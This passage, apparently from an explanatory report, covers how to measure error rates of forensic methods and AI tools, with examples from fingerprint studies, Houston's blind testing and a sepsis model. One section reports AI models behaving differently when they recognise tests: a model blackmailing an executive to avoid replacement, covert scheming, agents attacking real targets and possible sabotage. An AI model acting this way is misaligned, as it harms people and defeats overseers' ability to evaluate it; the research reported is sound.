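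That one example concerns who returned for a second test, so it does not establish which way the bias runs in the first. Khan and Carriquiry suggest inviting people drawn at random from professional membership lists, so that researchers would at least know how many declined. Khan and Carriquiry have also tried to identify testifying experts from court records in one state, and found it difficult but possible. Until somebody does this more widely, the published rates describe the people who took part, and applying them to other examiners is a matter of judgement.

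### What if examiners leave out the hard ones?

Many people who sign up for a study never finish it. About a third of those who enrolled in the 2011 fingerprint study gave no usable set of answers. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that participants in the firearms study left about 35 percent of the bullet comparisons unanswered over all its stages.

Missing answers bias the measured error rate if examiners tend to skip the items they would get wrong. Statisticians call such missing answers "non-ignorable", because ignoring them gives the wrong rate no matter how many answers are collected. Answers missing by chance do little harm, because the remaining ones are still a fair sample.

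Khan and Carriquiry looked for this pattern in a study of palm prints, one of the few whose researchers had released enough data. The researchers had linked four characteristics with higher error rates. Two of these, working outside the United States and working for an unaccredited laboratory, were also more common among the 49 examiners who had left more than half their items blank. For example, 29 percent of those 49 worked outside the United States, compared with 19 percent of all the examiners in the analysis. A gap at least that large would occur by chance 4.9 percent of the time, and the figure for unaccredited laboratories was 3.1 percent. The other two characteristics showed no such link. Both results are weak, and neither would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for running four tests.

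They also simulated how much missing answers could distort the error rate. They invented 173 examiners, each with 20 non-matching bullet comparisons. Ten examiners were wrong more than half the time, and the rest almost never made mistakes. About 18 percent of all answers went missing, but wrong answers went missing 87 percent of the time. The remaining answers matched the real study, with a false positive rate of 0.7 percent and the same number of examiners making errors. The true rate in the simulation was 3.6 percent.

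The simulation shows that a study could publish an error rate of 0.7 percent, with only a summary of who made the errors, when the true rate was five times as high, though it does not show that this happened. The firearms researchers later released more data, and Khan and Carriquiry report that every wrong identification came from an examiner who had answered every item. In their simulation, some of the error-prone examiners had left items blank. They concede that the simulation does not match the real pattern, but say nobody can rule out bias without knowing which items went unanswered.

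*Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) models the missing answers in the palm-print study. The 226 participants received a total of 4,972 non-matching comparisons and gave a decision on 2,560. Of these decisions, 12 were wrong identifications, a rate of about 0.5 percent. One model assumes that each examiner would have done as well on the missing items as on the others, and it also gives a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. Another model, in which the chance of answering can depend on whether the answer would have been wrong, gives a rate of 8.4 percent, or 28.4 percent if inconclusive answers also count as missing.

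Those high figures depend on examiners having foreseen almost all of their mistakes. In the 8.4 percent version, the best-fitting values imply that examiners answered about 60 percent of the items they would have got right but only about 1 percent of those they would have got wrong. The 2011 fingerprint study suggests that examiners do not foresee their mistakes that reliably, because they had rated only two of their six wrong identifications as difficult comparisons. Khan and Carriquiry do not present 8.4 percent as the true rate. They had trouble fitting the model to so little information, and they expect that details about the examiners and the items would lower the estimate. They want courts to see the results of both models, so that judges know how much the estimated error rate depends on the missing answers.

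The same point can be shown without a model. If all 2,412 missing palm-print answers had been correct, the false positive rate would have been 12 in 4,972, or 0.24 percent. If all had been wrong, it would have been 49 percent. The second possibility is absurd, but with almost half of the answers missing, the recorded answers alone can do little to narrow the range.

A black-box study should be designed so that examiners can't do the easy items first. Researchers usually attribute missing answers to busy examiners running out of time, but Khan and Carriquiry respond that busy examiners may start with the easy items. Hicklin and colleagues say that examiners in the handwriting study could not choose which comparisons to do, and that the items were ordered so that even someone who stopped halfway would have seen a representative range of difficulty. In the 2025 fingerprint study, examiners could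 not skip or reorder the pairs, and they completed about 91 percent of them. Weaker examiners may still have been more likely to give up, but with so few answers missing, this could not have distorted the result nearly as much as in the palm-print study.

The remaining objections are about whether the results apply outside the test. Examiners knew they were taking part in a study. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, also argue that fingerprint examiners have no standard method, so the measured error rates don't describe any particular method.

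### A checklist for testing an AI system

An AI system cannot decline to take part in a test or get too busy to finish it. But its developer can choose which version to submit and which results to publish, and the system can refuse to answer or produce something unusable. For the legal-aid office's deadline tool, the lessons from forensic science come to this:

- Choose test files at random from the office's real work, before anyone has seen how the tool handles them. Have two lawyers work out the right answers separately, without looking at the tool's output, and settle any disagreement before scoring. Include files with no deadline, and do not mention in the tool's instructions how many there are.
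- Add hard negatives, such as files full of expired deadlines or dates from a related case. Report the results for these separately, because the office can make the overall false positive rate almost anything it likes by changing how many it includes.
- Decide in advance how to treat refusals, "unclear" answers and crashes, and publish the count of each. Suppose the tool raises a false alarm on 18 of 900 files without a deadline and gives no usable answer on another 90. Its false positive rate is 2 percent of all the files and 2.2 percent of those it answered. If all 90 missing answers would have been false alarms, the rate would be 12 percent.
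- Let somebody with no stake in the result choose the files, keep the answers and do the scoring. If the vendor runs the test, ask for every run and every item, including the ones it left out of the published figures.
- Run each file several times with the same version and instructions to measure repeatability, then have different staff write the instructions to see whether the answers still agree. Five runs on 200 files are not 1,000 independent tests.

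## Do test results carry over to everyday use?

Suppose the legal-aid office follows the checklist and finds that its tool misses 3 percent of the deadlines in the test files. The tool could miss a larger share of next year's deadlines, which are the ones the office wants to know about. People and AI systems may behave differently when they recognize a test. The vendor may update the model after the test, or the office may change how it uses the tool. Next year's files may also differ from the test files.

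### Tests that people know about

Most proficiency tests are declared, meaning the people taking them know they are being tested. In a blind test, someone slips the test item into ordinary work so that whoever handles it treats it like any other item.

People often take special care with an item they know is a test. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, some chemistry laboratories analyse a test sample several times and report the average, but analyse a routine sample only once. Averaging hides the occasional bad reading. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which laboratories received both declared and blind samples, and made more false positives and more false negatives on the blind ones.

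Declared tests may also be easier than real work. Scurich and Albright (2026) note in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that error rates on one leading company's firearms tests are generally 1 percent or less. In one 2023 test, the company sent examiners four bullets to compare with a known gun that had fired none of them. Nearly everyone eliminated the one bullet that came from an obviously different type of gun, but 19 percent of the answers on the other three were false matches. Some examiners had assumed that the set must contain a match, and others had guessed because they misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers.

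Neither 1 percent nor 19 percent is a sound estimate of the error rate in casework, because nobody has shown how either test compares in difficulty with real cases. Expecting a match can be a problem in casework as well as in tests. Scurich and Albright point out that police sometimes use the request form to tell the examiner to match the bullets to a particular gun.

### How Houston hides its tests

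The Houston Forensic Science Center, which replaced the city's police laboratory, has run blind tests since 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the analysts, invents a case with a false name, a real Houston address and an incident number from the police records system. Staff take the evidence to the police property room for a barcode, then request the analysis in the name of an officer who has agreed to this. Case managers also act as intermediaries between the police and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes this arrangement as necessary for blind testing.

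The quality division knows the right answers because it makes the evidence. For example, it buys blood with a known alcohol concentration or uses the fingerprints of staff members it has registered in the local database under aliases.

By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases and recognised 51 as tests. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gives a gift card to anyone who spots a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses the analysts' reasons to make later tests more realistic.

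Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, but an answer could be satisfactory without being right. For instance, the laboratory accepted a failure to find a fingerprint's owner if the database search had not listed that person as a candidate.

*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), from CSAFE, a publicly funded forensic statistics centre, summarises results for 376 prints over two years. Examiners made no false matches, but they reported no match for 41 percent of the prints even though the right person was in the database. The search had shown them the right candidate in only two of those cases, so most of the misses came from the search rather than from the examiners' judgement. An ordinary black-box study would not reveal this, because researchers give examiners both prints.

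The firearms results come from 51 blind cases completed between 2015 and 2021, reported by Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*. Where the true answer was a match or a non-match, the examiners answered as follows:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns | 0 | 106 | 37 |

Every definite answer was correct. But only 37 of those answers involved different guns, and 37 correct answers, even if independent, would be compatible with a false positive rate of almost 8 percent. Two examiners also had to agree on each conclusion, so the results describe pairs of examiners. The laboratory deliberately included difficult items, such as bullets from Glock pistols, which leave poor marks, so the share of inconclusive answers may be higher than in real cases.

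Researchers disagree about whether examiners behaved differently when they spotted a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 reanalysis of the Houston data, which found that examiners were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they realised a case was a test. If this is true in general, studies in which examiners know they are being tested make them look more cautious than they are, and false matches may be more common in casework than in those studies.

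However, the evidence is limited. Only three of the 11 examiners spotted any tests. The tests they spotted weren't chosen at random, so the artificial-looking items may also have been harder to compare. Max Guyll, who led one of the declared studies of cartridge cases, told Undark that problems with the data prevent firm conclusions. The journal that published the reanalysis has opened an investigation. Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory, thinks there is a difference but cautions that so few examiners may not represent the roughly 900 in the country.

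Blind testing takes steady work. The Houston Forensic Science Center's programme covered 4,078 blind cases in its first ten years, and making the evidence took about 5,000 hours, or a little over an hour per case, according to minutes in the center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) papers. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. Test items can also end up in real systems. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) considered an incident in which the Houston laboratory accidentally uploaded two test profiles to CODIS, the national DNA database system.

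### Do AI systems behave differently in tests?

An AI model may recognise a test from clues such as placeholder names, an unusually tidy file or a contrived dilemma. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 records came from tests and which from real use. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

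Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and most of the evidence that it does comes from tests of misconduct. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), the company's model Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

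As in Houston, nobody had assigned these beliefs at random, so something else might explain part of the gap. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues addressed this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by altering the model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became less common when the reasoning mentioned a test and more common when the researchers removed such mentions.

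The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced this difficulty in 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July cybersecurity test in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. In October, it published a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had attacked a real software project.

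When the researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both, and the number of attacks alone doesn't show which. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when the researchers told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. This suggests that it didn't attack only because it thought the target was fictional, although it may not have believed them.

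There is less evidence that test awareness affects routine accuracy, such as whether a model reads a date correctly. For the legal-aid office, the more likely problems are that staff check summaries more carefully during a test and that test files are cleaner than real ones.

### What would a blind test of an AI need?

The office could adapt Houston's approach by having two lawyers work out the deadlines in closed files, then adding those files to the ordinary queue. They would be processed with the same scanner, account and instructions as new files, and only one person would know which files were tests. If staff normally correct the summaries, the test would measure their work too.

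Closed files are realistic, but their dates are old. Someone would have to move every date forward by the same amount and check that weekends and public holidays did not change the correct deadline. One overlooked date could reveal the test or make the answer key wrong. The office would also need to protect clients' confidentiality and remove the invented deadlines from its calendar afterwards, to avoid a mistake like the one with the DNA profiles.

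Houston aims for blind cases to equal about 5 percent of its casework. The same share would be 500 files a year for the office. If establishing the right answers takes an hour per file, one person would need about 13 working weeks, not counting the second lawyer's time or the time spent changing dates. A smaller programme would take less work, but the office would need longer to detect a problem.

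If testers cannot use real files, they have to build convincing imitations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated setting for testing AI models. To check its realism, the researchers asked the models to distinguish its records from records of real deployment, and none could do so reliably. That result applies only to the models tested, and a later model may notice something they missed. AISI also warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its current tests might not catch this behavior.

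### What counts as the same method?

Quigley-McBride and Blackall object to the fingerprint studies because examiners define their method loosely. Most follow a sequence called ACE-V, in which they analyse the crime-scene print, compare it with another print, evaluate the similarities and have a colleague verify the conclusion. But ACE-V does not specify how many features must agree or whether the colleague should know the first examiner's answer, so two examiners can follow it and apply quite different standards.

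The researchers accept that examiners in the black-box studies were usually right, but nobody knows which of the examiners' personal standards produced the good results. They argue that a field can have accurate practitioners and still lack foundational validity, which PCAST treated as a property of a specific method.

Eyewitnesses are much less accurate than fingerprint examiners. About a third of real eyewitnesses pick someone known to be innocent from a police line-up, even when the police follow good procedures. But researchers have spent decades testing those procedures, such as having the line-up run by an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is, so police know which steps make an identification more reliable.

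The fingerprint studies still have some value despite this argument. If the participants were a fair sample of the profession, the measured error rate would describe the average examiner, whatever standards each one used. But it would be a poor guide to a laboratory with unusual standards, and nobody would know which changes in practice made the rate out of date. In its report on firearms examination, the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2024) also held that error rates from existing black-box studies were not a suitable measure of the method's performance. It proposed that examiners tell courts both how well the method performs and whether they followed it.

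An AI system is easier to define because the office can record the exact model version, instructions, settings and connected tools, and keep them fixed. But a vendor may change the model without the office noticing.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured the effect of such changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by giving the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84 to 51 percent, while the older GPT-3.5 improved over the same period. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A programmer could delete the marks in seconds, but an automated system that ran the output directly would fail.

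Small changes to the instructions can also affect accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation, and found accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points for one model. The models they tested are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to layout, but the office can't assume that for its own task.

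A sensible policy for the office would match the new test to the change:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates or replaces the model | Any type of error may become more common | The whole task |
| Staff rewrite the instructions | Fixing one error may cause another | The whole task, including files that staff did not use while rewriting |
| The office adds a search tool | The search may fail to retrieve the page with the deadline | Every task that uses the search, with omissions counted separately |
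| The office buys a new scanner | The model may receive garbled dates | Scanned files |
| The summary's layout changes | The calendar software may misread a date | The transfer of dates to the calendar |
| Reviewers get less time | They may miss more of the tool's errors | The reviewers' catch rate, using planted errors |

Testing again costs less than the first test because the office already has the files and the right answers. The office should compare the old and new results file by file, because both versions may miss three deadlines in 100, but different ones. Reviewers who have learned to look for the old mistakes may then overlook the new ones.

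The College of Policing's guidance *Validation and verification* (2025) tells British police forces to lock an AI tool before trying it in real operations. Developers can keep improving a separate copy, but forces should test each new version. An office using a vendor's online model can do something similar if the vendor offers dated versions, although it will have to test a replacement when the vendor withdraws the old one.

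### DNA mixtures and the validated range

Even a fixed method may be used on cases unlike those in the test. The validated range is the set of inputs, tasks and system versions for which somebody has measured the error rate. That range can be narrow, as it is for DNA software.

When several people have touched a gun, a swab from it may contain a mixture of their DNA. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele analyze the mixture by calculating a likelihood ratio. A ratio of one million means that the laboratory's results would be a million times more probable if the suspect had contributed DNA than if an unknown person had contributed instead. The calculation becomes harder as the number of contributors rises, because their genetic markers overlap, and when one person left very little DNA, because some of that person's markers may not show up.

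In 2016, PCAST accepted this software only for DNA mixtures from up to three people, and only if the sample was large enough and the smallest contributor in question supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. Too few studies had tested it beyond those limits, especially studies by people other than its developers.

The software's users then collected more results, which Bright and colleagues published in 2018 as *Internal validation of STRmix™ – A multi laboratory response to PCAST*. The paper combined results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 DNA mixtures of three to six people. The likelihood ratios became less informative as the number of contributors rose and as the amount of DNA from the person in question fell, as they should when the evidence is weaker. A single overall accuracy figure would therefore hide the difference between easy and hard mixtures.

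The National Institute of Standards and Technology was more cautious in its 2021 draft review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*. The review concluded that too little data was public for outsiders to assess how reliably DNA mixtures were interpreted, including by software. Laboratories had run many tests, but they often published summaries instead of the results for each sample, so a reader could not check how the software had done on the tests most like a particular case.

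The limits matter in real prosecutions. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the software attributed 7 percent of the DNA in a three-person mixture to the defendant, far below PCAST's 20 percent minimum. The trial judge excluded the result, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2021. In a 2016 New York murder case, *People v. Hillary*, STRmix and TrueAllele gave different conclusions about the same evidence. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory that produced the DNA data had not validated the software for its own work.

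For the legal-aid office, the equivalent limits might be the length of the file, the quality of the scan and the number of legal proceedings it involves. If every test file was typed, shorter than 50 pages and about a single eviction, the 3 percent rate would not apply to a 400-page scan that includes an appeal. The office should record these features for each test file so that a lawyer can see whether a new file resembles any of them.

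### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although independent researchers had published little about how well it worked.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the sepsis model using 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from late 2018 to late 2019. The hospital's system had calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers used clinical criteria and diagnosis codes to determine who developed sepsis. They found 2,552 cases, or about 7 percent of the stays.

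A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, or 67 percent. It flagged 6,971 stays, 18 percent of the total, so only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. The model did identify 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, but doctors would have had to look through thousands of false alarms to benefit from those alerts.

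Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the adjustments hospitals should make before using the model. That is a fair point about setting the threshold, but changing the threshold would not change the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. The researchers had also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the two sets of figures differ partly because of the patients and partly because of the definition. Both differences matter to a hospital, which needs to know how well the model finds the condition its own doctors want to treat.

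A result from one hospital may not apply at others. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in a single network and found that the sepsis model worked better at some than at others.

In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, and had changed its definition of when sepsis begins. The Michigan results are for the older version, so they don't show how well the new one works.

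Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, evaluated the older version on about 77,000 patients at the same hospital. When they included scores from the whole stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model may have drawn partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A test that includes later scores gives a misleading picture of how well the model provides early warning, which is what hospitals bought it for.

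The legal-aid office could make the same mistake by testing its tool on closed files. If a later letter in the file says "we met the 17 March deadline", the tool can copy the date from there. In a live file, it would have to work the date out from the original notice. The test files should therefore contain only the documents the office had when it needed the summary.

### Testing on local data

The College of Policing requires forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing it has already had. In its guidance, the College gives the example of a tool trained on domestic abuse records, which might not work accurately for male victims or female perpetrators. A force with a different mix of cases could therefore get worse results than the developer did. The College also tells forces not to use overall accuracy to judge tools that predict rare events.

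Tools that write text need a different comparison. For software that turns interview transcripts into witness statements, the College suggests giving the same transcripts to the tool and to an experienced member of staff, then showing an expert both statements in random order. The transcripts should cover the range of subjects and difficulty that the force expects. The comparison shows whether the tool does at least as well as current practice, though an expert who sees only the statements could miss a fact that both left out.

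Forces can then try the tool on live data with a small group of users, as long as its output does not affect the public. The legal-aid office could likewise run the tool on new files for a month while lawyers continued to find the deadlines themselves. That would take little extra work, but the lawyers should record their answers before seeing the tool's.

A small local test can detect a large drop in performance. Suppose the vendor reports that the tool misses 3 percent of deadlines, and the office tries it on 100 of its own files that each contain a deadline. If the vendor's figure held for the office, the chance of 12 or more misses would be less than one in 10,000, so that result would be good reason to stop using the tool. Five misses would be much harder to interpret, because a tool with a 3 percent miss rate would miss at least that many in nearly one in five such tests.

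## Does a low error rate mean that this answer is right?

Suppose the legal-aid office has tested its tool on its own files and trusts the error rates. A lawyer then opens a summary that reports a deadline. She needs to know the probability that the file contains a deadline, given that the tool reported one. Statisticians call this probability the predictive value of the answer, and it can be low even when the false positive rate is tiny.

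### Base rates and predictive value

In the 2025 fingerprint study *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, examiners correctly identified 62.6 percent of the matching pairs and wrongly declared a match in 0.2 percent of the non-matching pairs. At those rates, a laboratory that compared 1,000 pairs of each kind would make 626 correct identifications and two wrong ones, so 99.7 percent of its identifications would be right.

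Now suppose the laboratory compares 1,000 pairs and only one matches. This could happen if staff searched a database for 50 crime-scene prints and compared 20 candidates for each, but only one print came from somebody in the database. On average, examiners would make 0.626 correct identifications and two wrong ones. Only about 24 percent of their identifications would be right, even though they were just as skilled as before.

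What changed is the base rate, the share of cases in which the thing sought is really present. Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

odds after the answer = odds before the answer × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

For the fingerprint figures, the ratio in brackets is 62.6 ÷ 0.2, or 313. Even odds become 313 to 1, and odds of 1 to 999 become 313 to 999, which gives the 24 percent. For an identification to be 95 percent likely to be right, about one comparison in 17 would have to be a true match.

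The base rate varies from case to case, and other evidence can raise it, so 24 percent is not a general measure of the reliability of fingerprint evidence. The false positive rate is also uncertain, and halving it would raise the 24 percent to 39 percent.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI tool that looks for rare problems. In the office's invented test, the tool found 90 percent of deadlines and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the files that had none. One file in ten had a deadline, so 83 percent of the reported deadlines were real. Suppose the tool is equally good at spotting a court order that lets bailiffs evict a client within a week, and that 10 of the year's 10,000 files contain one. It would flag nine of those ten files and about 200 others, so only 4 percent of its warnings would be right.

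A 4 percent chance of eviction is a good reason to open the file, but not to tell the client that bailiffs are coming. Opening 209 files to find nine urgent orders may be an excellent use of the lawyers' time. When the tool reports no order, it is right 99.99 percent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a tool that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

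### Which group does the answer belong to?

These calculations assume that the office knows which error rate to use. But every summary belongs to many groups, and the tool may do better on some than on others. Statisticians call the choice between them the reference class problem. Suppose the lawyer has a summary of a long, scanned file in Spanish, and the office's test produced these invented results:

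| Group | Files tested | Wrong summaries | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 1.6% to 3.7% |
| Long files | 200 | 12 | 6% | 3% to 10% |
| Long, scanned files in Spanish | 12 | 2 | 17% | 2% to 48% |

The first row gives a precise rate for a group made up mostly of short, typed files in English. The last row describes files like hers, but 12 tests are too few to distinguish a good tool from one that fails almost half the time. She could narrow the group further, to files from the same landlord or the same scanner, until it contained only the file in front of her, but then the tool would have no record at all.

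Statisticians often combine a small group's error rate with the rate for the wider group. The office might treat the 6 percent rate for long files as three errors in 50 tests. Adding the two errors in 12 Spanish scans gives five in 62, or about 8 percent. The office chooses the figure of 50 based on how similar it thinks Spanish scans are to other long files. With enough groups, a statistician can estimate this figure from how much the groups' error rates differ, but with only a few, it is largely a matter of judgement.

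People with a stake in the answer may also choose the group that suits them. A vendor would prefer the 2.5 percent, and a client who lost her home because of a bad summary would prefer the 17 percent. The office can limit this by deciding which features matter, such as length, language and scan quality, before it sees the results.

Fingerprint research shows how large the differences can be. Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020) describes a study by Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu in which 125 fingerprint agencies took a mandatory proficiency test. The test included two pairs of very similar prints from different sources. False matches made up 17 of 107 answers (15.9 percent) on one pair and 27 of 96 (28.1 percent) on the other. If examiners still recognised 62.6 percent of true matches among prints this similar, and a pair was as likely to match as not before it was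 examined, an identification would be only 69 to 80 percent likely to be right.

Two pairs are too few to give a general error rate for difficult prints. An examiner also can't apply these figures directly to a real case, because they cover only similar prints from different people, and she doesn't know whether her pair came from different people. She knows only how similar the prints look, so she needs the error rates for all pairs that look this similar, including true matches, and an estimate of how common true matches are among them.

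A defence lawyer can still fairly object when an examiner quotes an overall error rate below 1 percent for a smudged print. That rate includes easier comparisons, and the jury needs to know how well examiners do on prints as poor as this one. Researchers could try to find out, since To and Cuellar note that the responses from the 2025 study are public and that measures of print quality are available from its authors. But the published percentages imply only about 23 wrong identifications, most of them by one person. If researchers divided these errors by print quality, some groups would have hardly any, and the results might mainly reflect which prints that one examiner happened to receive.

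### Judging an answer by its nearest neighbours

The lawyer could look for the past cases most like hers instead of choosing a group in advance. In *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors* (2020), Lau and Biedermann proposed that courts do this for individual AI outputs. They compare it to how lawyers look for precedents.

The method needs a measure of similarity. For text, a simple one counts how often each word appears in each of two documents, scales the counts so that long documents don't dominate, and calculates the distance between the two lists of numbers. By this measure, "Lightly Row, Gently Row" is 0.72 from "Row, Row, Row Your Boat" and 1.41 from "Speed, Bonnie Boat", which shares no words with it. Software can measure distances between fingerprints or defendants similarly, using other features.

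Lau and Biedermann would then find the closest case in the system's training data and compare its known outcome with the new output. Suppose that software marks a document as irrelevant to a lawsuit. If the closest training document is very similar and people also labelled it irrelevant, the output is about as trustworthy as that label. If they labelled it relevant, the new document is probably a borderline case. If even the closest document is quite different, the training data contains no real precedent, and the lawyer should be sceptical of the output.

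In a fingerprint search, the nearest neighbours are the other candidates whose prints resemble the one from the crime scene. When the FBI searched its database for a print from the Madrid bombings, Brandon Mayfield's was fourth on a list of 20 candidates. Researchers in Lausanne later compared the Madrid print with more than a million others, including one from Ouhnane Daoud, the man Spanish police eventually decided had left it. Daoud's print came first with a similarity score of 14,153, but the runner-up scored 14,083. A court shown only the top candidate would not know that another had scored almost as high.

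The method has several limits, some of which Lau and Biedermann discuss. Software may measure similarity differently from people. Lau and Biedermann show two photographs of the actor Owen Wilson, one with glasses added, that hardly anyone would take for different men but that some face-recognition programs fail to match. A single neighbour is also weak evidence about a probability. If a system estimates that a defendant has a 30 percent chance of reoffending, a similar defendant who did reoffend doesn't contradict it, because the estimate implies that three in ten such people will. Looking at more neighbours helps, but the later ones are less similar, which brings back the trade-off between fit and amount of data.

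The legal-aid office may have no labelled eviction files from the model's training to search, because developers train language models largely on general text. The office could instead find the 30 of its own test files closest to the new one in length, language and scan quality, and count how many the tool got wrong. Lau and Biedermann propose using the outcomes of training cases, but counting the system's past mistakes answers the lawyer's question more directly. If three of the 30 summaries were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10 percent, with an interval from 2 to 27 percent. The lawyer still wouldn't know whether her summary is right, but she would have a good reason to check it.

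### Can the system's confidence sort good answers from bad?

Some systems attach a confidence score to each answer. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that answers scored at 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time. Calibration alone does not help anyone find the errors. If 30 of 1,000 summaries are wrong and the tool scores every summary at 97 percent, the tool is perfectly calibrated, but the lawyer still cannot tell which summaries to check.

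A useful score also separates good answers from bad. Suppose the tool gives 800 summaries a score of 99 percent, and six of them are wrong. It gives the other 200 a score of 90 percent, and 24 of those are wrong. By carefully reading the files for those 200, the lawyers could catch 24 of the 30 errors. Scores can be useful for sorting even if they are much too high. If the tool gave the two groups scores of 99.9 and 99 percent instead, the office could use its test results to work out the actual error rate for each score.

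Lau and Biedermann are sceptical of confidence scores. Their example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson was asked for an American city whose airports are named after a Second World War hero and a battle. It answered Toronto, with a confidence of about 30 percent. The right answer, Chicago, was a close second. They ask how anyone should compare 30 percent with 20 or 40 percent, because the number has meaning only within Watson's system and may work differently for different kinds of question.

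That is a strong objection to an untested score, but a tester could collect all the answers that Watson scored at about 30 percent and count how many were right for each kind of question. IBM had trained the scores on questions with known answers. The low score was a useful warning in this case, though one answer can't show whether the scores were generally reliable.

Evidence on whether people can tell when they are likely to be wrong is mixed. According to *Defining the Difficulty of Fingerprint Comparisons* (2018), the examiners in one research project recognised when they were likely to make an error. But examiners in the 2011 fingerprint study had not found most of their wrong identifications difficult, and the FBI examiner who wrongly identified Mayfield was certain. A person's confidence may therefore help to predict ordinary mistakes but be a poor guide to the rare ones that do the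 most harm.

This comparison can't show how well any AI model judges its own answers, so the office would have to test that directly. It should ask the model to score its answer to a specific question, such as whether the file contains a deadline, because a high score for the whole summary might reflect only what the summary includes. The office should then count the missed deadlines that came with high scores, because a policy of checking only low-scoring answers would let those errors through.

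### Reliabilism and the generality problem

Goldman (1979) argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. This view is called reliabilism. For example, someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief that it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from a great distance, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

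Reliabilism supports relying on a measured error rate. On this view, the lawyer could be justified in accepting a deadline even if she couldn't explain how the tool found it. But Goldman does not require a process to be perfect, so a low error rate might justify her in relying on the summary even when it is wrong.

Goldman also noticed that a process can be described broadly or narrowly, and that its reliability depends on the description. If the description fits only one occasion, the process is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, depending on whether the one belief it produced was true.

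Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argued that this difficulty is fatal. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The way she formed this belief can be described as using her eyesight, identifying a tree by its leaves, or identifying a tree from behind a solid barrier, since the window is one. People who do these things are right at very different rates, so reliabilists must explain which description counts. Conee and Feldman require a general rule that gives sensible verdicts and doesn't assume the answer by defining the process as "believing on good evidence".

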